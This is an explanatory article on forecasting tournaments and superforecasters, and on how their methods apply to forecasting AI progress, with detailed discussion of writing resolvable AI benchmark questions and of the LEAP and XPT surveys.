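# Forecasting AI progress with forecasting tournaments and lay forecasters

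## How forecasting tournaments made lay forecasters accurate on world events

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people give probabilities for the same precisely worded questions about the future and are scored once the answers are known. The best-known example ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of elections, wars and economic events a few months ahead. Many were lay forecasters, people without professional expertise in the subjects they forecast, and the best of them were accurate year after year. A short course in probability and working in teams both made the volunteers more accurate. The top 2% became known as superforecasters.

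Researchers have since used the same methods to forecast AI progress, with questions such as how high AI systems will score on a given test by a given date, or when they will match people at most cognitive work. Whether techniques that worked on geopolitics also work on AI progress depends partly on how large the original effects were, and partly on which features of the tournament made them possible.

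### Questions and scores

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as competitions on equal terms that reveal who gives the more accurate probabilities on which topics. Everyone has to answer in numbers, because people can read the same words as very different probabilities. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned landing at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against. The story comes from Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, and AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, retells it in its review *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

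A question also needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as each answer. For example, one tournament question asked about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012, and its criteria defined "significant" as at least 20 infections and five deaths. A question "resolves" when someone applies the criteria and declares the answer.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

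For example, on September 1, 2011, in the tournament's first year, the organizers asked whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the rate at which such clashes had occurred in earlier four-month periods. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. A forecast of 20% therefore scored (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, but it would have scored (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if there had been no lethal confrontation.

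The tournament averaged each person's score over the days a question stayed open, so people who had lowered their estimates over the weeks did worse than 0.64. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that teams with training averaged 0.72 on this question, which was worse than the average of about 0.66 for untrained people working alone, even though the trained teams had better methods. A single question therefore provides almost no evidence of skill, since an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five.

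Over many questions, forecasters can expect the lowest (best) score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes 20% can expect a score of 0.16 by reporting 20%, 0.20 by reporting zero and 0.25 by reporting 50%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper".

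The tournament's papers use an older form of the Brier score, which also adds the squared gap for the "no" side and so runs from 0 to 2. The scores quoted below are on the 0-to-1 scale, with the papers' figures halved to match.

### The IARPA tournament and the Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournament. In earlier work, Tetlock had asked professionals for political forecasts up to five years ahead, and they often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) recounts that a National Academy of Sciences report then urged the intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' probabilities. IARPA launched the tournament in response.

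Five university-based groups entered. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes how each recruited its own forecasters and built its own platform, but all answered the same questions. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, count more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions in total. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led from the University of Pennsylvania, won every year by a wide margin. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year. AI Impacts, drawing on Tetlock's book, reports that the project's official forecasts beat a simple average of ordinary forecasters' predictions by more than 60%. Part of that lead came from statistical formulas for combining forecasts, and the rest came from the forecasters themselves and how they worked.

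IARPA, not the researchers, chose the questions. Forecasters predicted, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012, whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011, and whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January. Most questions had two possible answers, but some had up to five or required a time window as the answer. The 199 questions from the first two years stayed open for 2 to 418 days, with an average of 102.

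The lay forecasters were not typical members of the public. Entry required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two thirds of the participants had some postgraduate training, 83% were men and 76% were US citizens. They scored about as well as MIT students on a short test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people catch themselves before giving an obvious but wrong answer. The project paid everyone who answered enough questions $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, and participants competed on public leader boards.

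The project also ran experiments inside the tournament. In the first year, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive no training, a module on thinking through scenarios, or a module on probability. Within each training group, some people forecast alone, some forecast alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, some worked in online teams of up to 25, and some traded in a prediction market, where prices stand in for probabilities. In the second year, the researchers kept probability training and teams, which had done best. They also put the 60 top scorers, five from each condition, in five elite teams of 12.

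### What each technique added

The 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions averaged a Brier score of 0.15. Spreading probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.265, a little above 0.25 because some questions had more than two answers. Participants' estimates were on the right side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% for guessing. Ordinary participants were therefore already well ahead of chance, and the experiments measured gains beyond that level.

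The table gives second-year average scores from Mellers and colleagues (2014), for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
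| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The probability module took about 45 minutes. It taught people to look for comparable past cases, average estimates from polls, models and experts where these existed, extend trends for continuously changing quantities, and watch for overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the control group in each of the four years. The gain was modest, but the training was short and its effect lasted for months. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls it a rare exception, since there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions. In the table, among people working alone, those with training did better in every period. Within teams the difference was small and uneven, perhaps because teammates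 passed on the same habits.

Teams had the larger effect. In the last week of a question, untrained people in teams scored 0.08, against 0.13 for untrained people working alone. The advantage over the whole life of a question was smaller, at about 10% according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. There had been good reason to expect teams to do worse, because independent forecasters' errors tend to cancel, whereas people in groups can follow one another, make less effort or focus on what everybody already knows. The researchers had given the teams guidance on how to criticize one another constructively and hold out for good evidence, so the result applies to teams with that preparation. Members who commented more were more accurate. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, people in the best teams wrote longer explanations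 and shared the discussion more evenly.

Training and teams still improved accuracy after Mellers, Ungar and colleagues added the date of the first forecast and the number of revisions to their statistical model. This suggests that the two techniques did not help only by prompting people to forecast later, when more news was available. Because participants were randomly assigned to training and teams, the tournament offers proper causal evidence for these two techniques alone.

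Selection produced the widest gap in the table. The top 2% of forecasters in the first year did not slide back toward the average in the second, as would be expected if luck had decided the ranking. AI Impacts, again citing Tetlock's book, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. But members of the elite teams also had talented colleagues and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, with 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in regular teams. No comparable group of top scorers stayed outside the elite teams, so the table cannot separate the effect of talent from that of the effort the new setting brought out. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters were partly discovered and partly created.

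People who never joined an elite team provide evidence for the "discovered" part. Mellers and colleagues (2015) left the superforecasters out of their main analysis, ranked everyone else after the first 25 questions closed, and followed the 100 best and 100 worst through the remaining questions. The gap between them stayed at more than half a standard deviation for two years. Some of the gap must reflect the training and teams that people happened to get, but early scores clearly helped predict later ones. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) also reports that elite crowds kept a large advantage even over ordinary crowds three times their size.

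Frequent updating had the strongest statistical link with accuracy of anything the project measured. The number of forecasts per question had a correlation of −0.49 with the Brier score (negative because low scores are good). The correlation was −0.30 for both being on a team and time spent deliberating, and −0.17 for training. However, forecasters chose how often to update, and part of the link is mechanical, since a person who returns to a question in its final week knows more than one who answered only on the first day. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast, the effect of updating vanished, while the effects of the other variables remained. Updating lets a forecaster use new information, but it is a weaker indicator of how well they judge a question at the start, which matters to anyone who needs a forecast long before the answer is due.

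### How far ahead superforecasters could see

Tetlock's book, as cited by AI Impacts, reports that superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead beat regular forecasters predicting 100 days ahead. In a later seminar, Tetlock said that superforecasters at 400 days did about as well as regular people at 80, using a different measure of how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Neither comparison matches the popular claim that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as well as other people did 60 days ahead.

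The most detailed figures come from *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a white paper from Good Judgment Inc, which grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' work. The paper compares 219 superforecasters with 14,179 users of the company's public website on 108 questions, matching forecasts made on the same question on the same day. The superforecasters' average error score was 0.083, 36% lower than the public's 0.130. Throughout the 300 days before resolution, the superforecasters' average error stayed below the public's average error at 30 days before resolution.

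The size of the superforecasters' lead depends on when it is measured. It seems tenfold in the comparison above, but much smaller in another from the same data, where the public's score on the final day was about equal to the superforecasters' score 30 days out. The questions were open for 214 days on average, so the scores at 300 days also come from fewer and longer-running questions than the scores at 30 days.

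The 2014 experiment allows a check of this head start on a single set of questions. Superforecasters scored 0.125 in their first week, slightly better than the 0.130 that untrained people working alone scored in the last week. Questions were open for about three months on average, so the superforecasters were roughly three months ahead. They had no such lead over people in ordinary teams, who reached 0.08 by the last week. Superforecasters can therefore have a large head start, but no single number of days describes it, and all of these measurements stop at little more than a year.

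### What the superforecasters did differently

Superforecasters tended to start from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. Drawing on research and interviews, Tetlock advises taking this "outside view" first and only then adjusting, cautiously, for the details of the case. In the China Sea question, for example, suppose lethal clashes occur at a steady rate and the chance of one within four months is 20%. With two months left, the chance is 1 − √0.8, or about 11%, and with 20 days left it is under 4%. A forecaster who follows this rule lowers the estimate a little each week that passes without a clash, and takes a large scoring penalty on the rare occasion when one occurs.

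Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tag each prediction with the parts of the course they had used. According to AI Impacts, forecasts tagged "comparison classes", the course's term for base rates, had an error about a third lower than those with the next-best tag. But the forecasters chose the tags themselves, and they may have used comparison classes mainly on questions with obvious precedents, which are easier to forecast.

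Superforecasters revised their forecasts often and in small steps. In Karvetski's data, they made almost 11 forecasts per question and changed them by 3.6 percentage points at a time, while users of the public site made 2.8 forecasts per question and changed them by 5.9 points.

Personality mattered less than popular accounts of superforecasting suggest. Mellers, Stone and colleagues measured "active open-mindedness", a readiness to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs, and found a correlation of −0.10 with the Brier score, on which lower is better. Intelligence and political knowledge each had a correlation of −0.22. Tetlock's earlier distinction between "foxes", who draw on many small ideas, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big one, did not significantly predict accuracy. It is easier to pick good forecasters by watching them forecast than by testing them beforehand. A model that used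 only traits and knowledge had a multiple correlation with accuracy of 0.31, and adding training, teamwork and forecasters' behavior during the tournament raised it to 0.64.

In 2021, Ville Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model that separates three sources of forecasting error: bias, a consistent lean in one direction; lack of information, which keeps a forecast from telling likely events from unlikely ones; and noise, random scatter unrelated to the evidence. They applied the model to data from the IARPA tournaments. Karvetski cites their finding that superforecasters were better than their peers at limiting noise.

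In Karvetski's figures, superforecasters did better than the public on all three measures. Their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 for the public. They gave an average of 74% to outcomes that came true and 12% to outcomes that did not, while the public gave 68% and 16%. When several superforecasters answered the same question on the same day, their estimates had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 10.2 for the public. The standard deviation is an imperfect measure of noise, because people who read each other's reasoning will converge even if none of them has become a steadier forecaster.

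In 2014, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues had attributed much of the superforecasters' success to "resolution", the ability to separate events that will happen from events that will not. The two accounts are compatible, because random scatter in forecasts makes that separation less clear. A person who removes the scatter therefore gains resolution without learning any new facts.

### The conditions under which the methods worked

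There is some reason to expect the methods to work for questions about AI too. AI Impacts points out that none of the advice is specific to geopolitics, and that people who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others. But all of those questions came from one tournament, which had features that questions about AI may not share.

The tournaments asked about many separate events. Forecasters in the two-year sample answered 121 questions on average, and a wrong idea about Greek debt did little harm to a forecast about Taiwan's election. Superforecasters earned their status by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and included more than 100 questions (Atanasov, 2023). *Crowd Prediction Systems* warns that seasons with fewer questions may identify top performers less reliably. If AI systems improve faster than people expect, forecasts about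 a dozen different tests may all miss in the same direction, and the twelve results then provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. Researchers can check for this by measuring how strongly errors on different AI questions are correlated.

Forecasters got feedback quickly because the project recalculated scores whenever a question closed. Questions closed throughout the season, so people could see what they were doing wrong while there was still time to change it. Mellers, Stone and colleagues connect this with an argument by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that skill develops only where the environment is stable enough to learn from and people get to practice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, lists a shortage of resolved forecasts among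 the weaknesses of AI forecasting. It remains to be tested whether AI questions that close sooner can supply the practice, and whether skill at those questions predicts skill at longer-term ones.

Many questions also had usable base rates. Naval clashes, credit downgrades and the fall of prime ministers have happened often enough that their frequency in one decade is a fair guide to the next. An AI system's first success at a task has no such history. Forecasters may be able to extend a trend instead, but that works only while the rate of change holds, and they would have to judge when it will speed up or stall.

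The last condition is a short time horizon. Most IARPA questions resolved within a few months, and in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen toward chance by five years out. Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events. Good calibration means that things called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A question about which AI system will lead a ranking next spring is within the range the tournament tested, but one about the state of AI in 2040 is more than a decade beyond it.

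## Writing questions about AI that can be settled

Nobody can score a forecast of "how good AI will be in two years", because people who watch the same system at work can disagree about how good it is. Question writers have to ask instead about something that forecasters will accept as settled, such as a test score, a sales figure or the result of a vote. Each of these covers only part of what people wanted to know.

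Two surveys show the choices in practice. In late 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, invited people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and about 420 did. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Philip Tetlock co-founded, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP regularly puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

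### What a question can measure

The most common way to settle a forecasting question about AI is to use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. AI Digest used five, including FrontierMath, which contains several hundred very hard math problems, and RE-Bench, which contains seven open-ended problems in machine learning research. Benchmark scores are precise, and forecasters can extend the trend in past scores. But the scores can overstate ability. Epoch AI, the research organization behind FrontierMath, notes in its review of the survey that models can sometimes guess a problem's final answer from an informal argument. RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. A forecaster could therefore predict the RE-Bench score exactly without knowing whether AI can do a researcher's work.

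Public events, such as a contest medal or the solution of a famous problem, are closer to what most people mean by progress. One LEAP question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of them by July 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the full criteria. The answer is yes only if the institute reports a solution, either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. In the second case, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the result probably depended on it. A correct proof could therefore count as a no if it arrived too close to the deadline for the institute to report it in time.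 A question about a contest medal needs similar rules on time limits and on who marks the AI's answers.

A company's rating of its own models can draw on tests that outsiders cannot run. In 2023 OpenAI published a framework for rating its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. AI Digest asked for the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. But the company interprets its own criteria. A model could be rated "high" in the second area if it gave people with basic training "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating such a threat, and OpenAI's staff judge what is meaningful. Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters gave low probabilities partly because they expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report higher risks.

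Unlike benchmarks, revenue shows what customers will pay for, but it also depends on prices, marketing and competition, and private companies do not have to publish it. When FRI's researchers asked which AI company would have the highest recurring revenue at the end of 2026, they planned to resolve the question using company disclosures or, if those were unavailable, the median of estimates from at least three business news outlets.

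The remaining option is to let people decide the answer afterward. A panel can weigh everything at once, including abilities that no benchmark covers, but its members may apply different standards, and its membership may change. FRI therefore fixed the mix of experts for one such verdict, due in 2030, at 40% computer science, 35% policy, 15% industry and 10% economics. A single named judge is quicker and cheaper. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, was the judge for the AI Digest survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he also chose the scoring method, and so stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. FRI also asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies such as the credit card or electricity, but it considered this question too subjective even for a panel and said in advance that it would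 never resolve the answers.

### How questions fail

**The rules on tools.** MATH is a benchmark of problems from math contests. In 2021 a researcher commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on it by the end of June in each of the next four years. The best qualifying score in June 2023 was 69.6%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. That August another team reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. This result came too late to affect the 2023 answer, but it mattered for the 2024 and 2025 questions.

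A reader asked whether such results counted, because the version of the question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not exclude them. The designers of the original questions had meant to forbid calculators, but had said so in a comment elsewhere on the site. They had good reason to forbid them, because on some contest problems a short program can try 1,000 possible answers and pick the one that works, which requires little mathematical skill. They did not object to calculators on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, because many of the original exams allow them. No single rule on tools suits every benchmark, and forecasters need to see the rule before they answer.

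**Starting figures can go out of date.** Most people start from the current value and estimate how far it will move. In December 2024, while the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model. The best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24%, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, rose from 55% to 71.7%. The organizers updated the reference figures several weeks after the launch, but some forecasters' written explanations still started from 55%. On FrontierMath, the median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median afterward was about 10% above it. The AI Futures Project therefore ranks the 138 people who answered before o3 separately from the 275 who answered after.

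The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had the same problem in the spring of 2026. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon". This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes at a given success rate. On April 20, FRI began asking what the best time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year, and gave 1.5 hours as the current figure. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed. The median forecasts for December were between 3 and 3.5 hours, but a forecast of 3 hours made after May 8 was already too low.

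Revenue figures also go out of date quickly. AI Digest asked forecasters to predict the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and gave a starting point of $4.7 billion. The OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple within a year. Tripling gives $14.1 billion from the old figure and $19.2 billion from the newer one. The actual total was $30.4 billion, so the old figure explains some, but not most, of the error.

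Forecasters could also have misread the word "annualized", which means revenue at the current rate, for example the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. If the annualized rate grew steadily from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the companies would have earned only about $15 billion over the year, roughly half the correct answer. But when Epoch AI read the 33 explanations that forecasters had written, it found only two that were clearly about full-year revenue. Nine mentioned annualized revenue, and the other 22 were too vague to classify. Anyone who simply multiplied the starting figure would have reached the same forecast under either reading.

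Sometimes the starting figure is wrong. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and told the panel that the share was 2% in late 2024. A later version of the study behind that number gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% is nine times the first figure but only a little over four times the second. Nobody knows whether the panel would have forecast a higher share if it had seen the revised figure.

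The measurement behind a question can change before the question is settled. The starting figure of about 24% on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own tests of o3, but the final answer came from Epoch AI, whose best score for the same model was 18.7%. Forecasters who projected growth from OpenAI's figure therefore started too high relative to Epoch AI's results. A benchmark's tasks can also change. A July 2025 update altered most of the tasks in OSWorld, which tests everyday computer use, and about a tenth of its tasks depend on live web data. The survey's answer for OSWorld also changed, from 66.3% to 72.6%, after Epoch AI first published its review.

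The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating from medium to high during 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and the organizers voided the question. This was fair to the forecasters but wasted their work on it. If a company drops a category just before its rating would have risen, voiding the question also removes a "yes" from the record.

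**Scores near the ceiling.** A benchmark stops being informative when the best systems solve nearly everything on it, and the practical ceiling can be below 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, separate analyses suggest that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty, and only 87% were solved by any of the models that Epoch AI had run. The median forecast for the best single model was 88%, and the actual score was 80.9%. Some forecasters also predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum implied by the survey's background notes.

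When a question is settled by published scores, the answer depends on which scores are published as well as on what models can do. Cybench is a benchmark of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Many forecasters who explained their answers thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. Their forecasts therefore combined a guess about what companies would publish with a guess about what models could do. The median forecast was 62%, and the published result was 82%. On RE-Bench, the final score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, might have done better, but the survey had no scores for them.

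FRI planned for several of these failures in its FrontierMath question. If the tasks change, FRI will pay for a test on the April 2025 version. If nobody has reported a score in the final year, perhaps because systems have passed 90% and testers have lost interest, at least three outside experts will help determine the answer. FRI may also adjust or reject a score if the problems were in the model's training data. These rules leave FRI some discretion, but forecasters know in advance who will use it and in what circumstances.

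### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

In LEAP's first round, FRI also asked about AI progress as a whole. Panelists read three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher with occasional human guidance. In the "moderate" one, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and taxis can drive themselves anywhere a person can drive. In the "rapid" one, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, which can also write prize-worthy novels and reduce years of research to months or days.

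FRI then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. It will settle the question by polling the panel, or a similar one, that December. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid" and 28% would choose "slow". But in the report of November 10, 2025, Murphy and colleagues presented these shares as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Gizmodo also reported the 23% as the chance experts gave to the AI industry's timeline.

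Critics soon pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

The two numbers can differ a lot. Suppose a panelist gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance. If it happens, the panelist expects 90% of the panel to recognize it. If it does not, the panelist expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of votes is

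0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18.

The panelist should therefore answer 18%, almost twice the probability they give to the scenario. This assumes that FRI scores answers by squared error, as it did here. The best answer under that rule is the average of the possible outcomes. If FRI instead scored answers by the plain distance between forecast and result, the best answer would be the median outcome, 10%.

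The calculation can also be reversed to get the probability of the rapid scenario from a panelist's answer. The probability is (*s* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*), where *s* is the predicted share, *a* is the share expected to choose "rapid" if that scenario happens, and *b* is the share expected to choose it if it does not. For a panelist who answered 23%, the probability is about 16% if *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, about 4% if *b* is 20% instead, and 26% if *a* is 60% and *b* is 10%. FRI had not asked for *a* or *b*, so nobody could work out the probabilities from the answers.

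By early December FRI had corrected the report. It kept the 23% figure but now described it as the share of LEAP panelists that the average expert thinks will say the rapid scenario is the closest match. The correction could not change how panelists had understood the question. At least one superforecaster admitted answering as if FRI had asked for a probability rather than a share of panelists. Others may well have done the same, since the question and its scenarios filled more than three pages and FRI itself had confused the two in its report. The 23% is probably a blend of both kinds of answer.

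FRI's researchers defended the design by saying that they wanted to score the forecasts eventually, and that a vote would give a definite result even if people still disagreed in 2030 about how fast progress had been. They also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, which is true of most of them. But the scenario percentages were the only panel results that the report's summary gave to support one finding, that experts expect much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do.

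Another objection was that even the slowest scenario was ambitious. One critic noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until about mid-2032. The comparison is loose, because the robots in the slow scenario need help and work in only some homes. Still, panelists could not choose less progress than the slow scenario, and its name may have led them to treat it as a minimum. The critic also cited an earlier FRI survey in which the format of a question strongly affected the answers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events.

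One of the report's authors, speaking personally, replied that the extinction result was about the special difficulty of eliciting very small probabilities. The author added that "best matching" covers any outcome slower than the slow scenario, and agreed that the report should have included those words. Some panelists had thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This reply defends the question but not the original summary, which described "slow" as a plateau near current abilities. A panelist who expected no progress and one who expected dishwasher-loading robots would both have chosen "slow", so the 28% does not show how many experts expect a plateau.

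FRI's researchers have since asked about panel verdicts in clearer ways. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reused the three scenarios but had people give the probability that an expert panel would choose each one, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Economists gave "rapid" 14% on average. In the spring of 2026, FRI asked for the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. With a majority rule like this, the panelist in the example above would answer 10%, the same as their own probability. The two probabilities can still differ if a forecaster expects the majority to be wrong. One critic therefore suggested asking people both what they think will happen, which cannot be scored, and what they think the panel will decide, which can.

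### A checklist and a rewritten question

- Name the exact measure and version, the deadline, and whose measurement counts.
- State which tools and training data are allowed, and whether unreleased models count.
- Give the current figure with its date, from the same source that will provide the answer. If it changes while the survey is open, score earlier and later forecasts separately.
- Decide in advance what happens if the tasks change, scores reach the ceiling, the category disappears or nobody publishes a result.
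- Make clear whether the answer is a probability, an amount or a share of votes.
- Before launch, have a few people explain the question in their own words.

Take the question "How good will AI be at software engineering by the end of 2027?" It names no measure and no judge. A version that someone could score might read:

> What will be the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR has published for any AI system by December 31, 2027? Give your 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles in hours. Use METR's central estimate, and include unreleased systems and any tools that METR allows. If METR revises its tasks, use its latest estimate for each system. If METR reports only that the figure exceeds some limit, that limit is the answer. If METR publishes no estimates after June 30, 2027, three evaluators, named before the survey opens and barred from forecasting, will decide the answer by March 31,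 2028.

Question writers should list the current record beside the question, with its date and the name of the system. But the answer will not show whether companies still need as many software engineers. That requires a second question, such as one about the number of software developers in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment figures.

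## Choosing between superforecasters, domain experts and the public

Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but mostly on geopolitical questions. AI researchers know far more about AI, but few have had their forecasts scored. Members of the public are the easiest to recruit, and the first superforecasters were also volunteers.

When researchers began testing superforecasters and domain experts on AI, there was little evidence on any subject that superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Many people have heard that they are, and therefore think it is easy to choose between the two groups.

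### Did superforecasters beat the experts?

The belief comes partly from Tetlock's research before the IARPA tournament. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he says this work showed that subject-matter experts were overconfident and had many classic biases in judgment. But Tetlock had no proven amateur forecasters to compare them with, so the research could not show whether anyone else would do better.

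AI Impacts quotes Tetlock as saying that the Good Judgment Project as a whole beat a prediction market of professional analysts by 25 or 30%. People often repeat a less careful version, that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30% even though the analysts could use classified information.

The consultancy Arb Research traced the claim to a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the two sides' forecasts on 139 questions. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) explains that the winning forecasts came from a formula that combined the latest forecasts of the project's volunteers, gave more weight to people with better records and more expertise, and then moved the result toward 0% or 100%. Thousands of those volunteers were ordinary forecasters, and only a few dozen were superforecasters. Goldstein and colleagues also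 picked this formula after seeing the results, although several others performed within 2% of it.

When the project's volunteers traded in a prediction market, as the analysts did, the two markets were about equally accurate. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. Much of the 30% difference therefore probably came from the formula the project used to combine forecasts, which the study did not try on the analysts' forecasts. Good Judgment acknowledges in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

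The analysts may not have been experts on the subjects they were forecasting, either. They chose which questions to answer, and a reader of Arb's review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the price of the ruble.

Arb looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts and found few good ones. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one, an unpublished extension of an earlier study, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. In the others, the experts had goals besides accuracy, or there were too few of them to make a good combined forecast. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of this research did not include superforecasters. His objection is fair if the review is treated as a test of superforecasters, but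 the lack of such research also means there is little support for the popular claim that they outperform experts.

The authors thought there was a 40% chance that expertise matters more in machine learning than in politics. Their main reason was that people need to understand how AI systems improve before they can predict which abilities will come next. Most adults have followed elections and wars in the news for years, so amateurs start with a passable idea of how they work, but in 2022 few people had a similar understanding of how AI systems learn.

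### How the XPT worked

From June through October 2022, FRI brought superforecasters and domain experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It asked about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change. Some questions would resolve within two or three years and others not until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find early events that reliably predict the long-run outcome.

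The public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people who had studied existential risks "formally or informally" and could spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. Pay ranged from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, compared with $150 or $250 a season in the Good Judgment Project. Participants also received the kind of training that had worked in that project. The organizers also approached university departments, company research labs and organizations that work on existential risk. Two analysts then judged applicants' expertise from their publications and work history.

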